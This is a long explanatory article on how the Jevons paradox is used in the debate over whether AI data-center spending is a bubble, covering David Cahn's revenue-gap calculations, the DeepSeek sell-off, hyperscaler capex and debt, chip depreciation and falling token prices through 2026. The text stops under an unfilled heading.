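# The Jevons paradox in the debate over an AI investment bubble and continued frontier scaling

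## Cahn's revenue question and the Jevons reply, 2023 to January 2025

The Jevons paradox occurs when people learn to use a resource more efficiently and end up consuming more of it in total. It is named after the English economist William Stanley Jevons, who described it for coal in 1865. Since early 2025, AI companies and their investors have cited it against the charge that they are building too many data centers. They argue that because AI keeps getting cheaper, people will use so much more of it that total demand will rise. Critics reply that usage can soar without bringing in enough revenue to pay for the data centers.

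Language models read and write text in small units called tokens, and providers usually charge by the token. Training a model takes a great deal of computing, and running the finished model for users, which the industry calls inference, takes more with every request. Training and inference both run mostly on GPUs, a type of chip sold mainly by Nvidia. Many of these chips go to the hyperscalers, the few companies with the largest data-center fleets: Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and, in some counts, Oracle. Their spending on long-lived assets, here mainly data centers and the chips in them, is called capital expenditure, or capex. They spend this money before they know how much customers will pay to use the result.

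### Cahn's calculation

In mid-2023 Nvidia forecast a jump in sales and then beat that forecast. Many investors read this as evidence that AI was earning money, though the money came from companies buying chips. That September David Cahn, a partner at the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, asked who those companies' customers would be.

Cahn, in *AI’s $200B Question*, worked upward from Nvidia's sales. By the end of 2023 Nvidia would be selling GPUs at an annualized rate of about $50 billion, meaning a recent month's or quarter's sales multiplied up to a full year. Every dollar spent on a GPU brings roughly another dollar of cost for running it in a data center, which makes $100 billion. The business that finally sells something made with the GPU, such as a startup with a coding assistant, also has to earn a margin. Cahn put this at 50%, so that costs may take up only half of revenue,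 and revenue therefore has to reach $200 billion. Written as a formula:

required revenue = GPU sales ÷ (GPU share of data-center cost × (1 − margin)) = $50 billion ÷ (0.5 × 0.5) = $200 billion

The total would be higher if it included a profit for the cloud companies that own the GPUs and rent them out.

Cahn compared the $200 billion with a deliberately generous guess at AI revenue. OpenAI was reportedly taking in $1 billion a year. Microsoft expected $10 billion from its AI products, and Cahn assumed $10 billion each for Google, Meta and Apple. He assumed $5 billion each for Oracle, ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent, X and Tesla. Cahn called these "dummy assumptions". They add up to $71 billion, which leaves what the post described as a hole of more than $125 billion for each year of capex at that level.

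Nine months later, in the week that Nvidia became the world's most valuable company, Cahn repeated the calculation in Sequoia Capital's *AI's $600B Question*. He used the same method, but the starting figure had tripled. TechSpot's *Big Tech needs to generate $600 billion in annual revenue* reports that he now used a forecast of $150 billion in annualized Nvidia data-center sales by the end of 2024.

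| | September 2023 | June 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's annualized data-center sales (forecast) | $50 billion | $150 billion |
| Doubled for the rest of the data center | $100 billion | $300 billion |
| Doubled again for a 50% margin | $200 billion | $600 billion |
| AI revenue Cahn allowed for | about $75 billion | about $100 billion |
| Gap | over $125 billion | $500 billion |

The $100 billion is implied by the other two figures. Almost all of the revenue estimate was still assumed. Cahn kept the earlier placeholders, allowed for a few more companies and noted that OpenAI's revenue had grown from $1.6 billion in late 2023 to $3.4 billion.

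The $150 billion turned out to be somewhat high. Analysts' average forecast for Nvidia's data-center revenue in the quarter to January 2025 was $34.0 billion, and individual estimates ranged from $31.8 billion to $38.1 billion (S&P Global, 2025). At an annual rate, the average is $136 billion, which would lower Cahn's total to $544 billion.

The two doublings matter more than that. In 2023 Cahn described the non-GPU half of the cost as energy, and some readers objected. In his 2024 post, he broadened it to include buildings, backup generators and other costs, and pointed out that Nvidia had given investors the same ratio in October 2023. If GPUs were three quarters of the cost, the required revenue would be $400 billion instead of $600 billion, which would still leave a gap of $300 billion.

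Cahn's 2023 post compares annual revenue with "lifetime revenue", the $200 billion that one year's chips must bring in over all the years they run. Press coverage dropped the distinction, as in Tom's Hardware's *AI industry needs to earn $600 billion per year*. The lifetime and annual figures are equal only once capex has stayed at the same level for as long as the chips last. If chips last five years, $600 billion in lifetime revenue means $120 billion a year for each year's purchases, and the total reaches $600 billion a year only after five years of such purchases. Cahn's 2024 figure is therefore best read as the annual revenue the industry would have to grow into if it kept buying at that pace, and it would be far too high as a measure of money already lost. The pace of buying then rose, and Cahn repeated the calculation in 2026 with larger inputs.

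Guido Appenzeller, an investor at the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), offered an early rebuttal. According to Ben's Bites' *a16z investor*, he expected AI to become a component of every product that contains software, so that $50 billion of GPUs could easily be spread over the $5 trillion the world spends on information technology. Even Cahn's $200 billion would be 4% of that. The comparison shows that the budgets AI might draw on are large enough, but not that their owners would spend the money on AI, which was what Cahn had asked.

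### The railroad comparison

Others told Cahn that GPUs were like railroads, where trains and towns follow once the track is laid. In the 2024 post, Cahn agreed that uses for the GPUs would probably follow, but argued that this would do little to help whoever had paid for them.

The owner of the only railroad line between San Francisco and Los Angeles can charge high prices because there is room for only so many lines. GPU time, however, is much the same from every seller, and new companies kept entering the rental market. When fixed costs are high, marginal costs are low and no firm has monopoly or oligopoly power, competition tends to push prices down to marginal cost. Cahn gave airlines as an example. Even in railroads, most investors did not profit, and many lost their money in the speculation.

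Chips also lose value faster than railroad track. Nvidia had announced the B100, with 2.5 times the performance of its predecessor, the H100, for 25% more money, which halves the price of a unit of computing. Buyers of H100s in 2024 would soon compete with owners of the newer chip, and Cahn thought the market overestimated what the H100s would be worth in three or four years.

Cahn was still optimistic about AI itself. The notes to an August 2024 interview, 20VC's *Sequoia's David Cahn on AI's $600BN Question* (2024), list among its topics whether one can believe both that AI will change the world and that capex is too high. Cahn takes both positions in his posts. He predicts that AI will create a huge amount of economic value and that overbuilding will speed this up, because a glut of GPUs makes computing cheap for the startups that rent it. He expects the harm to fall mainly on investors.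 Cahn had already accepted in 2023 that cheaper computing would lead to more products and more use, so predicting more use does not by itself answer his argument.

### DeepSeek and the Jevons reply

On January 20, 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. DeepSeek (2025) described it as on par with OpenAI's reasoning model o1 in mathematics, code and reasoning. The company released it under a licence that lets anyone use it and charged $0.55 per million input tokens and $2.19 per million output tokens. It had reportedly trained V3, the model R1 is built on, for $5.6 million, compared with $100 million for OpenAI's GPT-4. Some people suspected DeepSeek of hiding the true cost, but the research group Epoch AI examined the charge and found it implausible. DeepSeek saved some of the money by keeping its chips busy. The Kent Clark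 Center's *Coal, AI & Jevons* explains that the company split tasks over many chips more efficiently than its peers and began each step before the last one had finished. The same article put DeepSeek's planned price for V3 at less than a tenth of what Anthropic charged for its model Claude.

Investors concluded that if a leading model needed so few chips, the industry might need fewer than it had ordered. On Monday, January 27, Nvidia's shares fell 17%, erasing $589 billion of market value. According to The Edge Singapore, this was the largest one-day loss in US stock market history. The previous record was about $279 billion. The selling spread along the supply chain. *Nvidia sheds $600 billion in market cap* (McKenna, 2025) reported falls of over 19% for the chipmaker Broadcom, roughly 15% for Oracle and more than a quarter for the power company Vistra, whose shares had boomed in 2024 on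 expected demand from data centers.

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, answered the same day, writing "Jevons paradox strikes again!" and predicting that AI use would "skyrocket" as the technology became more efficient and accessible (Rogelberg, 2025, *Satya Nadella believes Chinese AI startup DeepSeek could be a win*). Bank of America analysts used the term in a note to clients, saying they expected companies to use more AI as products became "simultaneously smarter and cheaper" (Fortune, 2025). Within about a week, Planet Money's *Why the AI world is suddenly obsessed with a 160-year-old economics paradox* (2025) was explaining the paradox to a general audience.

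Nadella gave a longer version on Microsoft's earnings call two days after the post, describing DeepSeek as part of an existing trend (Microsoft, 2025). By his account, Microsoft had typically gotten more than twice the inference per dollar from each generation of hardware, and more than ten times from better software with each generation of models. When token prices fall, he said, "people can consume more" and developers write more applications. He called this good news for a hyperscaler, but named customers as the big beneficiaries of such a cycle, because innovations like DeepSeek's become a commodity that everyone uses.

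Microsoft's own results that quarter gave some support to both sides. Its AI business had reached annualized revenue of $13 billion, up 175% in a year, and customers wanted more AI computing than the company could supply. Capex for the quarter was $22.6 billion, or about $90 billion annualized. Comparing that with AI revenue is rough, because some of the capex served ordinary cloud business and more than half of the cloud and AI part went into assets meant to earn money for 15 years or longer. Still, the comparison shows why a shareholder might keep asking Cahn's question. Microsoft's shares fell 4.2% the next morning, Fortune (2025) reported. Investors had several worries besides AI spending, including growth at Azure, the company's cloud service, which had come in at the low end of its forecast.

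### What Jevons observed

Jevons wrote *The Coal Question* about the fear that Britain would run short of cheap coal. He called it "wholly a confusion of ideas" to believe, as many of his contemporaries did, that better engines and furnaces would make the coal last. The coal an industry burns is the number of works multiplied by the coal each one uses. When ironmasters learn to smelt with less coal, their profits rise and attract capital, the price of iron falls, and people buy more of it. Eventually the increase in the number of furnaces more than offsets the coal saved in each. In Scotland, the coal needed per ton of iron had fallen to less than a third of its former amount while the iron industry's total coal consumption had risen tenfold, so iron output must have grown more than thirtyfold.

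Much of the growth came from new uses. Thomas Savery's early steam engine wasted so much heat that hardly anyone could afford to run it. Jevons wrote that "it consumed no coal, because its rate of consumption was too high." Later engineers made the engine at least ten times as efficient in under a century, and steam took over draining mines and then driving machinery. Jevons expected steam ploughs to follow, since they already worked and were only a little too expensive to beat horses.

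Nadella makes the same kind of argument for AI. On the earnings call he said that a leading model that costs too much to serve "won't generate any demand". Agents, programs that carry out a task by calling a model repeatedly and acting on each result, show how a lower price can create demand. If a task takes 300 calls of 10,000 tokens each, it uses 3 million tokens. At $10 per million tokens the task costs $30, so a buyer who values it at $5 does without. At $1 per million it costs $3, and the buyer pays, which creates new demand for 3 million tokens. By contrast, someone who asks a chatbot a few questions a day was already paying only pennies for the tokens and has little reason to ask ten times as many. Narayanan and Pace (2025), in *Will Neural Scaling Laws Activate Jevons’ Paradox in AI Labor Markets?*, distinguish demand from new uses and users from demand from existing users buying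 more. They cite electricity as a precedent, because its later uses dwarfed lighting, though many of them took years to appear.

The modern slogan leaves out the limits of Jevons's claim, which was about tons of coal. Jevons did not say that mine owners would earn more, and wrote cautiously, in a parallel with money, that lower taxes and tolls raise gross revenue and only "sometimes even nett revenues". Jevons also warned that Britain could not keep the benefit of more efficient engines to itself, because foreign competitors were free to adopt them too. This warning is close to Cahn's point about pricing power.

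### Tokens, chip-hours and dollars

The price elasticity of demand, e, is the percentage rise in the quantity bought for each 1% fall in price. If e is constant, the number of tokens sold varies as price^(−e), and total spending, which is price times quantity, varies as price^(1−e). A price cut therefore raises total spending if e is above one and lowers it if e is below one.

With an elasticity of 0.8, a tenfold price cut raises token use to 6.3 times its old level but lowers spending to 63% of what it was. At an elasticity of 1, people buy ten times as many tokens for the same money. At 1.3, they buy 20 times as many and spend twice as much.

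To close Cahn's 2024 gap, revenue would have to rise sixfold, from about $100 billion to $600 billion. For a tenfold price cut to do this alone, the price elasticity of demand, e, would have to be about 1.8. For a hundredfold cut, it would have to be about 1.4. Revenue can also grow for reasons other than lower prices, such as better models or companies learning what to do with them, and that growth would close the gap just as well.

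Narayanan and Pace make the role of quality explicit in a model where consumers divide their spending between goods made by AI and goods made by people. What decides the outcome there is the elasticity of substitution, σ, a measure of how readily buyers accept one kind of good in place of the other. With the human price set at 1, the AI price at p and a preference weight α for the AI good, AI's share of spending is

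αp^(1−σ) ÷ ((1 − α) + αp^(1−σ))

If α is 0.2 and the AI price falls from half the human price to a twentieth of it, AI's share of spending rises from 33% to 83% when σ is 2, but drops from 15% to 5% when σ is 0.5. In this model, AI cannot take over spending, however cheap it becomes, unless it is good enough to stand in for human work. Narayanan and Pace suggest that the industry's talk of Jevons, strictly a claim about price elasticity, could be seen as a "sleight-of-hand" for the less popular ambition of winning a large share of all spending by displacing human labor. The model is theoretical and does not estimate σ, but it shows that anyone who expects AI revenue to rise must assume σ is high.

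People who invoke Jevons may mean that buyers will use more tokens, that GPUs will run for more hours, or that customers will spend more dollars. How the hours move depends on why the price fell. If DeepSeek's engineers find a way to produce each token with a tenth of the chip time, and the price falls in step, then total chip-hours move exactly as spending does. If the price falls because sellers accept thinner margins or because an hour on a chip gets cheaper, each token takes as much chip time as before, and chip-hours move with tokens. After a tenfold price cut:

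| Elasticity | Tokens | Dollars spent | Chip-hours, if each token needs a tenth of the chip time | Chip-hours, if margins or chip prices fell instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 6.3 times | 0.63 times | 0.63 times | 6.3 times |
| 1 | 10 times | unchanged | unchanged | 10 times |
| 1.3 | 20 times | 2 times | 2 times | 20 times |

Real price cuts combine changes in the chip time per token and in the hourly price of a chip. On Cahn's figures for the B100, each token takes 40% as much chip time as before, but an hour of chip time costs 25% more, so the price per token halves.

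Coal corresponds to chip-hours, and the work it did corresponds to tokens. The shareholders who sold Nvidia in January 2025 were betting on the first row of the table, where the saving in chip time is passed on in full and fewer chips produce more tokens. Nadella was betting on the last row. If he was right and the price of a chip-hour held steady, spending would rise along with chip-hours, and Jevons's effect in its original sense would have answered Cahn. But Cahn had argued that the price would fall because too many companies were renting out the same kind of chips, in which case data centers could be full and still not earn back what they cost.

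Token counts cannot settle the question because they rise in every row. Andreessen Horowitz, which has reason to hope the Jevons argument is right, later conceded this in *Jevons or Bust*, which asks whether the growing demand for tokens is "paying demand" and finds it hard to say. Cahn's gap is in dollars, so only higher revenue can close it. For falling prices to raise revenue, the price elasticity of demand must be above one, and it must be well above one if price cuts alone are to close the gap. The people who cited Jevons in January 2025 were assuming such an elasticity, which researchers tried to measure only later.

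## Data-center spending and the bubble warnings, 2025 to autumn 2026

The companies that Cahn had questioned kept building after the DeepSeek sell-off, and faster than before. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, adds up the capex of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta from their quarterly reports. The total for the third quarter of 2026 was 84% higher than a year earlier and came to 84% of what the four had spent in all of 2024. Fitzgerald's totals and growth rates give this series:

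| Period | Capex of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta |
|---|---|
| 2024, average quarter | about $63 billion |
| Third quarter of 2025 | about $114 billion |
| First quarter of 2026 | about $133 billion |
| Second quarter of 2026 | about $172 billion |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $210 billion |

In January 2026 the four companies planned to spend about $640 billion that year. By October their plans had risen to $720–740 billion, and Fitzgerald thought $1 trillion was likely for 2027. Forecasts had been lower. In December 2025, IEEE ComSoc's *Hyperscaler capex > $600 bn in 2026* (2025) put 2026 spending at just over $600 billion, even with Oracle included, and attributed about three quarters of it to AI.

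The table omits Oracle. Dubach's *Jevons Paradox in AI* (2026) includes it and puts spending at $230 billion for the third quarter and $560 billion for the first three quarters of the year. The companies' own reports add up to slightly more for the third quarter, $238.7 billion. Amazon spent $78.7 billion and Alphabet $51.4 billion, by Fitzgerald's count. Microsoft spent $45.2 billion (the Chinese news service 财联社, *微软，业绩全面超预期*, 2026) and Meta $34.9 billion (Xinhua, *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct*, 2026). Oracle, whose quarter ran from June to August, spent $28.5 billion (24/7 Wall St., *Oracle Q1 FY2027*, 2026).

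The difference probably comes from finance leases, long rental contracts that accountants treat much like purchases. Epoch AI found that Microsoft counts new finance leases as capex, Meta counts only the repayments on them, and Alphabet and Oracle leave them out. Fitzgerald's figure for Amazon includes them. Without them, Amazon's total seems to be about $70 billion, judging by the share Fitzgerald assigns to its cloud unit, Amazon Web Services (AWS), and the five companies then add up to $230 billion. The nine-month figure looks low by the companies' own definitions. The four companies in the table had spent over $515 billion, and the $28.5 billion Oracle spent in its latest quarter brings that to about $544 billion. That leaves only $16 billion of the nine-month figure for Oracle's previous two quarters combined, which is little compared with its latest quarter.

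Data centers used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, according to Enlit World's *AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge* (April 2026). The International Energy Agency projected in November 2026 that they will use 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030 under governments' stated policies, with AI facilities causing about three quarters of the increase. That is growth of about 16% a year, far slower than the growth in spending. The agency does not expect more because grid connections are slow and chip packaging, memory and power equipment are in short supply, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*, which reported the projection. Microsoft has already cut its 2026 spending plan by $5 billion because other companies were late in handing over data-center capacity, Fitzgerald reports.

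### The warnings of 2025

In August 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told reporters that investors as a whole were overexcited about AI and that somebody would lose "a phenomenal amount of money". He compared the mood to the dot-com bubble, when smart people had become overexcited about something real. In the same conversation, he said OpenAI would spend trillions of dollars on data centers. Cahn had taken nearly the same position a year earlier.

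The following month, the consulting firm Bain estimated in its *Global Technology Report 2025* that meeting the demand for AI computing in 2030 would take about $500 billion of capex a year. Cloud companies have historically been able to sustain capex of about a quarter of their revenue, so this would require $2 trillion of annual revenue. Bain calculated that even if companies moved all their on-premises computing to the cloud, and also spent everything AI saved them in sales, marketing, customer support and research on new data centers, the total would still fall $800 billion short. Bain's estimate is independent of Cahn's, since it starts from expected demand instead of Nvidia's sales, and it concerns yearly revenue from the outset. Its obvious weakness is that most of the money it counts comes from existing budgets, whereas the Jevons argument is about uses that nobody has yet budgeted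 for.

On October 8, 2025, two official bodies compared share prices with those of the dot-com years. One was the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the British financial system. It wrote that the risk of a sharp market correction had increased because valuations of AI companies looked stretched and the five largest companies made up close to 30% of the S&P 500, the highest share in 50 years. The committee listed events that could bring prices down, including a shortage of power, data or materials and a conceptual breakthrough that changed how much infrastructure AI needs. Investors had feared such a breakthrough in January, and the committee did not assume that extra demand would make up for its effect.

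Kristalina Georgieva, head of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), said the same day that valuations were heading toward the levels of the internet boom 25 years earlier. The IMF's chief economist, Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas, thought a crash might lose shareholders money but probably would not cause banks to fail. He told Reuters that AI investment had grown by less than 0.4% of US output since 2022, compared with 1.2% during the dot-com boom between 1995 and 2000, and that companies were not paying for it with debt.

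Both of Gourinchas's reassurances have since weakened. Klein (2026), in *The Changing Shape of the U.S. AI Capex Boom*, puts US business spending on computers, telecoms equipment and data-center buildings at 2.5% of output in the third quarter of 2026, compared with an average of 1.3% from 2009 to 2024. Klein's categories differ from the IMF's, but the increase of 1.2 percentage points is as large as the one Gourinchas gave for the dot-com years. The companies have also begun to borrow.

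### The fiber precedent

In the late 1990s, telecom companies laid fiber-optic cable across the United States and under the oceans. This is the best-known case of an overbuilt network, and the most awkward one for the Jevons defense, because demand kept rising. Executives at WorldCom, one of the largest of these companies, said internet traffic was doubling every 100 days. The mathematician Andrew Odlyzko and his colleague Kerry Coffman, then at AT&T, estimated that it was doubling about once a year. Over three years, traffic would grow about eightfold at their rate and about 2,000-fold at WorldCom's.

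Eightfold growth in three years, extraordinary in almost any industry, still left most of the new fiber unused. Engineers had meanwhile learned to send many colors of light through a single strand, which multiplied the capacity of cable already in the ground. Cheaper bandwidth did encourage people to use more of it, as Jevons would have predicted, but not enough to absorb the added capacity, and prices collapsed. Global Crossing and WorldCom both went bankrupt in 2002, and traffic kept growing over networks that new owners had bought cheaply.

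AI companies reply that their equipment is not idle. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, told investors in October 2026 that customers were "gobbling it up" almost as fast as Amazon could install it (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*). AWS says it is sold out into 2028, according to Second Order by TKN's *Hyperscalers Stack* (2026). Oracle reported that 97.9% of its GPU capacity was in use. The leaders of the five hyperscalers had made the same case in October 2025, when the companies first spent more than $100 billion in a quarter. They denied making speculative bets and said they needed the data centers just to keep up with customers (Lee and Williams, 2025).

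This is a good reply to the telecom comparison for now. Telecom companies lacked traffic almost from the start, while the hyperscalers in late 2026 have more demand than their machines can serve. AWS's sales grew 39% in a year, and its operating income rose from $11.4 billion to $17.8 billion (Amazon, 2026). Cahn's prediction that competition would push the price of computing down to its marginal cost does not fit a market in which every large seller is turning customers away.

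A shortage in 2026 is weaker evidence about 2028, when the data centers now under construction will be open. AWS had sales of $46.0 billion in the third quarter and, by Fitzgerald's count, spent more than that, $51.1 billion, on capex. Jassy expects sales to grow by 40% or more in both 2027 and 2028, which would take them from an annual rate of $184 billion to at least $360 billion. If they grow by 20% a year instead, they would reach $265 billion, nearly $100 billion a year less than Amazon had built for.

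The value of an order book also depends on whether the customers can pay. Oracle has $664 billion in contracted future revenue, more than seven times the revenue it expects this fiscal year, but much of it depends on customers such as OpenAI that do not yet earn enough to pay. S&P Global (2026) observed in March that demand for AI computing exceeded supply at Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft, but that analysts could not yet link the spending to appreciable returns.

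### How long the chips last

Fiber-optic cable laid in 1999 could still carry traffic in 2010, so later demand benefited whoever owned it by then. If demand for AI takes ten years to arrive, it will come too late for chips bought today to serve it.

Accountants spread the cost of equipment over the years they expect to use it, and call each year's portion depreciation. For $100 billion of hardware with no resale value at the end, it works out like this:

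| | Six-year life | Three-year life |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly cost, years 1 to 3 | $16.7 billion | $33.3 billion |
| Yearly cost, years 4 to 6 | $16.7 billion | none, but the company must buy new hardware |
| Yearly profit if the hardware earns $30 billion a year after running costs | $13.3 billion | a loss of $3.3 billion |
| Total earned over the hardware's life | $180 billion | $90 billion |

The third row depends on accounting, and a company can improve it by assuming a longer life for its chips. The last row depends on how long the chips actually earn money. Late demand does the most harm when chips have short lives. If the hardware stands idle for its first year, the owner loses a sixth of its earnings with a six-year life and a third with a three-year life.

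In November 2025, Michael Burry, the investor who became famous for betting against US mortgages before 2008, accused the hyperscalers of overstating their profits by spreading the cost of chips over too many years. He wrote on X that Nvidia's chips have a product cycle of two to three years, yet the companies had been lengthening the useful lives they assume. He estimated that they would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028, and that in 2028 this would overstate Oracle's profits by 27% and Meta's by 21%.

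Burry was right that the assumed useful life of the equipment matters a great deal. Alphabet told investors that about 65% of its technical spending in the third quarter of 2026 went to servers and networking equipment, with useful lives of generally six years. That is roughly $33 billion of equipment, which adds $5.6 billion a year in depreciation. A three-year life would double the annual figure. At Microsoft, chips and other short-lived equipment rose from half to about three-quarters of capex in a year, 财联社 reports.

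His reason for expecting short lives is less convincing. A product cycle measures how soon Nvidia brings out something better, but an old chip can still earn money as long as customers will pay more than it costs to run. Not every company had lengthened its schedule, either. At the start of 2025, Amazon shortened the assumed life of some of its servers from six years to five, citing the pace of AI development.

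Rental prices have so far supported the companies' position. Oracle told investors in September 2026 that it had renewed or resold every GPU contract that expired in the quarter at 20% above the old price, and that most of those GPUs were at least four years old (龙, in *甲骨文电话会*). This contradicts a three-year life for those chips and Cahn's 2024 worry about what they would be worth by now. But companies bought far fewer chips four years ago, and these contracts came up for renewal during a shortage. The much larger number of chips bought in 2026 will reach the same age in 2030, when they will compete with all the chips built since.

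Meta's plans show how much can depend on when demand grows. The company told investors that its AI model Muse is very expensive to run, but that it expects to make Muse more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year, which would let it turn a profit once revenue reaches scale. The hardware Meta bought to run the inefficient version could then do ten times the work, so Meta would need ten times the use to keep it fully used.

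### Debt and customers financed by their suppliers

A company that overbuilds with its own cash disappoints its shareholders, but one that overbuilds with borrowed money can also harm its lenders and, through them, companies that have nothing to do with AI. In 2025 the hyperscalers usually answered bubble warnings by saying that they paid for data centers out of the money their businesses brought in. This was largely true then, and it set them apart from the telecom companies of 2000.

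Capital expenditure (capex) now takes up much more of the hyperscalers' operating cash flow. Epoch AI fitted trends to the accounts of the five hyperscalers and found that cash from operations was growing by about 23% a year and cash capex by about 70%. On those trends, capex would exceed cash from operations around the third quarter of 2026. The four companies in Fitzgerald's count had $209 billion of free cash flow, the cash left after capex, in the twelve months to September 2025. In the following twelve months they had $62 billion, and in the latest quarter only Microsoft's was still positive. Amazon's operations brought in $168.3 billion over twelve months, about 80% of what it spent on property and equipment. Saxena (2026), in *Capex to Consume Nearly All Hyperscaler Operating Cash Flow in 2026*, reports a similar projection by the London firm Arete Research.

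These companies remain very profitable, and Amazon or Alphabet could stop building data centers and have plenty of cash within a year or so. Oracle, by contrast, owes $125 billion, and 凤凰网科技's *甲骨文云收入大涨62%，资本开支激增至285亿美元* (2026) notes that it has less cash and a lower credit rating than its large rivals. Meta has turned to shareholders for funding through a $35 billion stock sale.

Some of the obligations do not appear in capex. Alphabet had $924 billion of future purchase commitments at the end of September 2026, along with $152 billion of leases that had not begun and other obligations. Meta is providing a fifth of the $41 billion cost of data centers in Louisiana and Texas, and other investors are providing the rest. Meta will pay rent from 2028 and 2029. Such commitments make spending harder to stop, which weakens the argument that a rich company can always cut back.

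Suppliers also put money into the companies that buy from them. In September 2025 Nvidia signed a letter of intent to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, in stages, as OpenAI installed data centers full of Nvidia's systems. Amazon, which owns part of Anthropic and rents computing to it through AWS, booked $9.5 billion of pre-tax gains from the investment in the third quarter of 2025. The telecom equipment makers Lucent and Nortel had likewise lent money to young network companies, which spent it on the lenders' equipment. When those customers failed, the loans went bad and the orders stopped at the same time.

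If a chipmaker invests $10 billion in an AI company that spends it all on chips, the chipmaker reports $10 billion in sales but receives no more cash than it paid out. In effect, it has exchanged chips for shares. That can be a good trade if the AI company later finds customers, and a supplier may know better than most investors whether it will. Until then, the sale is not evidence that anyone outside the industry wants to pay for AI. Cahn's question was about those outside customers, so such sales do not narrow his gap.

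### Why companies build anyway

In *The Game Theory of AI CapEx* (2024), Cahn gave one of the better explanations of why sensible companies might build too much. He argued that AI threatens a business worth hundreds of billions of dollars a year to the large cloud companies, so when one builds more, the others have to follow. Shortages speed up this race, because any land, power and workers that a company doesn't secure now will go to a rival. Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive, had told investors that summer that the risk of investing too little was "dramatically greater" than that of investing too much.

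To illustrate this reasoning with made-up numbers, suppose a company would lose $50 billion if it built and demand turned out weak, and would lose $300 billion of business to rivals if it held back and demand turned out strong. Building is then the better choice whenever the chance of strong demand is above one in seven, so the company could think it 80% likely that it was wasting its money and still be right to build.

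That justifies the decision for one company, but it does not help the industry as a whole, because every rival can reason the same way. If they all build and demand is weak, they will all have empty data centers and falling prices. On Cahn's account, the hyperscalers would spend much the same whether they expected enormous demand or merely could not rule it out. Their spending of $210 billion in a quarter is therefore weak evidence of how much revenue they expect, though people often take it as a sign that the best-informed buyers foresee enormous demand. In October 2026 Jassy gave investors both reasons, saying that he expected enormous demand and that AI was a once-in-a-lifetime opportunity Amazon would miss if it spread its spending over 25 years.

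### Cahn's 2026 recalculation

In an outlook Sequoia published at the start of the year, Cahn wrote that AI's end revenue was still in the tens of billions of dollars a year, while planned investment over five years was in the trillions. He wrote that suppliers worried their customers' customers were not as healthy as they would like. When he repeated his calculation in 2026, spending had reached $1.5 trillion, and the revenue needed to justify it was about $3 trillion, five times his 2024 figure.

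The larger number is only twice the smaller. This fits his old method if the $1.5 trillion already covers whole data centers and not just the GPUs, leaving only the 50% margin of the companies selling AI products to add. That margin is now the assumption to question. If those companies accept 30%, the requirement falls to $2.1 trillion.

The hyperscalers' own plans give a smaller total. The four companies in Fitzgerald's count expect to spend $720–740 billion in 2026, and Oracle expects to spend $90–95 billion in its fiscal year to May 2027. If three quarters of the combined spending is for AI, as IEEE ComSoc estimated, the AI share is a little over $600 billion, which would require about $1.2 trillion of revenue at Cahn's margin. His larger figure must therefore include other builders, a longer period or both.

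As in 2023, the resulting $3 trillion is revenue over the life of the equipment. That is $500 billion a year if the chips last six years and $1 trillion a year if they last three. The $500 billion difference is as large as Bain's projected capex for all of 2030. Even the lower figure is several times the revenue Cahn saw at the start of the year, and it covers only the equipment in his total, not the trillion dollars that Fitzgerald expects four companies to spend in 2027.

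## What buyers did as token prices fell, December 2025 to November 2026

Cahn's 2026 total requires AI revenue to grow many times over, and according to the Jevons argument, falling prices will bring much of that growth. By late 2026, researchers and companies had published several measurements of what buyers do when tokens get cheaper. The results look contradictory, partly because people mean different things by "the price of AI."

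### Which price fell

The fixed-capability price is the lowest price at which a buyer can get a given level of model performance. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) measured it in *The Price of Progress* using benchmarks, which are standard tests run on many models. They multiplied the number of tokens each model used on a test by the lowest price any seller charged per token, then tracked how the cost of a given score changed between April 2024 and November 2025. That cost fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year on graduate-level science questions and competition mathematics. The decline was similar for software engineering, though the data were much thinner. After excluding the effects of cheaper hardware and stronger competition, they attribute a decline of about a factor of 3 a year to better algorithms.

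Others report much faster declines. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites estimates that prices fall by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the test and the score. Gundlach and colleagues attribute part of the difference to the number of tokens that newer models use to reason. If a new model costs half as much per token but uses four times as many tokens, the same task costs twice as much, even though a comparison of token prices would show a cut.

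The cost of using the best available model has risen. Gundlach and colleagues found that running frontier models on the same tests cost 3 to 18 times more each year, because the models were larger and reasoned for longer. Dubach cites a recent example from tests by the firm Artificial Analysis. At maximum effort, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 used 218 million output tokens on the tests, almost three times as many as the median model, and cost about $10 per task. At low effort, it used about a tenth as many tokens.

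The average price paid is total spending divided by total tokens, so it can rise or fall as buyers switch models. If a company buys all its tokens at $10 per million and then moves half of them to a $1 model, its average price falls by 45%, although no seller has cut a price. On OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can reach hundreds of models through one interface, the average hardly changed in 2025. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues found in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (2025) that buyers paid about $1 per million input tokens and $2 to $4 per million output tokens throughout the year. Older models got much cheaper, but buyers kept moving to better ones.

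Google publishes the clearest figures on volume. It processed 9.7 trillion tokens a month in May 2024, about 480 trillion a year later and over 3.2 quadrillion in May 2026, according to Google's *I/O 2026* (2026). Growth was about 50-fold in the first year and 7-fold in the second. Few of Google's users pay by the token, however. Developers, who buy access to its models through interfaces called APIs, used about 19 billion tokens a minute in May 2026, which would be about a quarter of the total. API traffic is still growing fast. It rose 40% in three months to nearly 32 billion tokens a minute, compared with 7 billion a year earlier, according to Rijo's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (2026).

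Dubach finds that that 4.6-fold growth roughly matches the yearly fall in the fixed-capability price, which would leave revenue flat. Dubach acknowledges that this proves little, because Google doesn't sell its tokens at fixed-capability prices. To learn how buyers respond to prices, researchers need data on what those buyers paid.

### Measuring the response

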